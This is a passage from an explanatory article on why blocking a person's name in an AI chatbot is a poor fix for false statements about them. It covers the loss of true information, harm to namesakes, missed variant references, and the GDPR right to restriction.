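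A block is quick and does not require anyone to understand the cause of the error, but it also removes all true information about the person. ChatGPT could no longer falsely state that Hood had paid bribes, but it also could not state that he had helped expose them. For Berg, a block would remove her qualifications along with the fraud conviction, and a patient looking for her would find nothing. In a 2024 complaint about a wrong birth date, noyb reported that OpenAI had said it could not block the date without blocking all information about the person.

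Blocking a name also affects everyone else who has it. If 50 people are called Anna Berg, a filter that protects one of them also blocks answers about the other 49, who didn't ask for it. It could hide a namesake's true fraud conviction, or cut off an answer about a novelist or a school class list because the name appears in it. People with common names are the most likely to be confused with someone else, and blocking their names affects the most bystanders.

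Filters also miss other references to the same person. A block on "Anna Berg" may not stop "A. Berg", a misspelling, or "the physiotherapist who left Northside in 2023". If the filter acts only on the final text, the false match stays in the stored record and can reach customers who receive the data in another form.

A temporary block is still reasonable when a system generates an accusation of a serious crime and the operator needs time to find the cause. This resembles the GDPR's right to restriction, which keeps disputed data out of use while the controller checks them. A narrower filter would block only sentences that connect the physiotherapist with the fraud case, while still allowing sentences about her qualifications and the other woman's record. However, the software would have to identify which Anna Berg a sentence is about, and its failure to do this caused the error.
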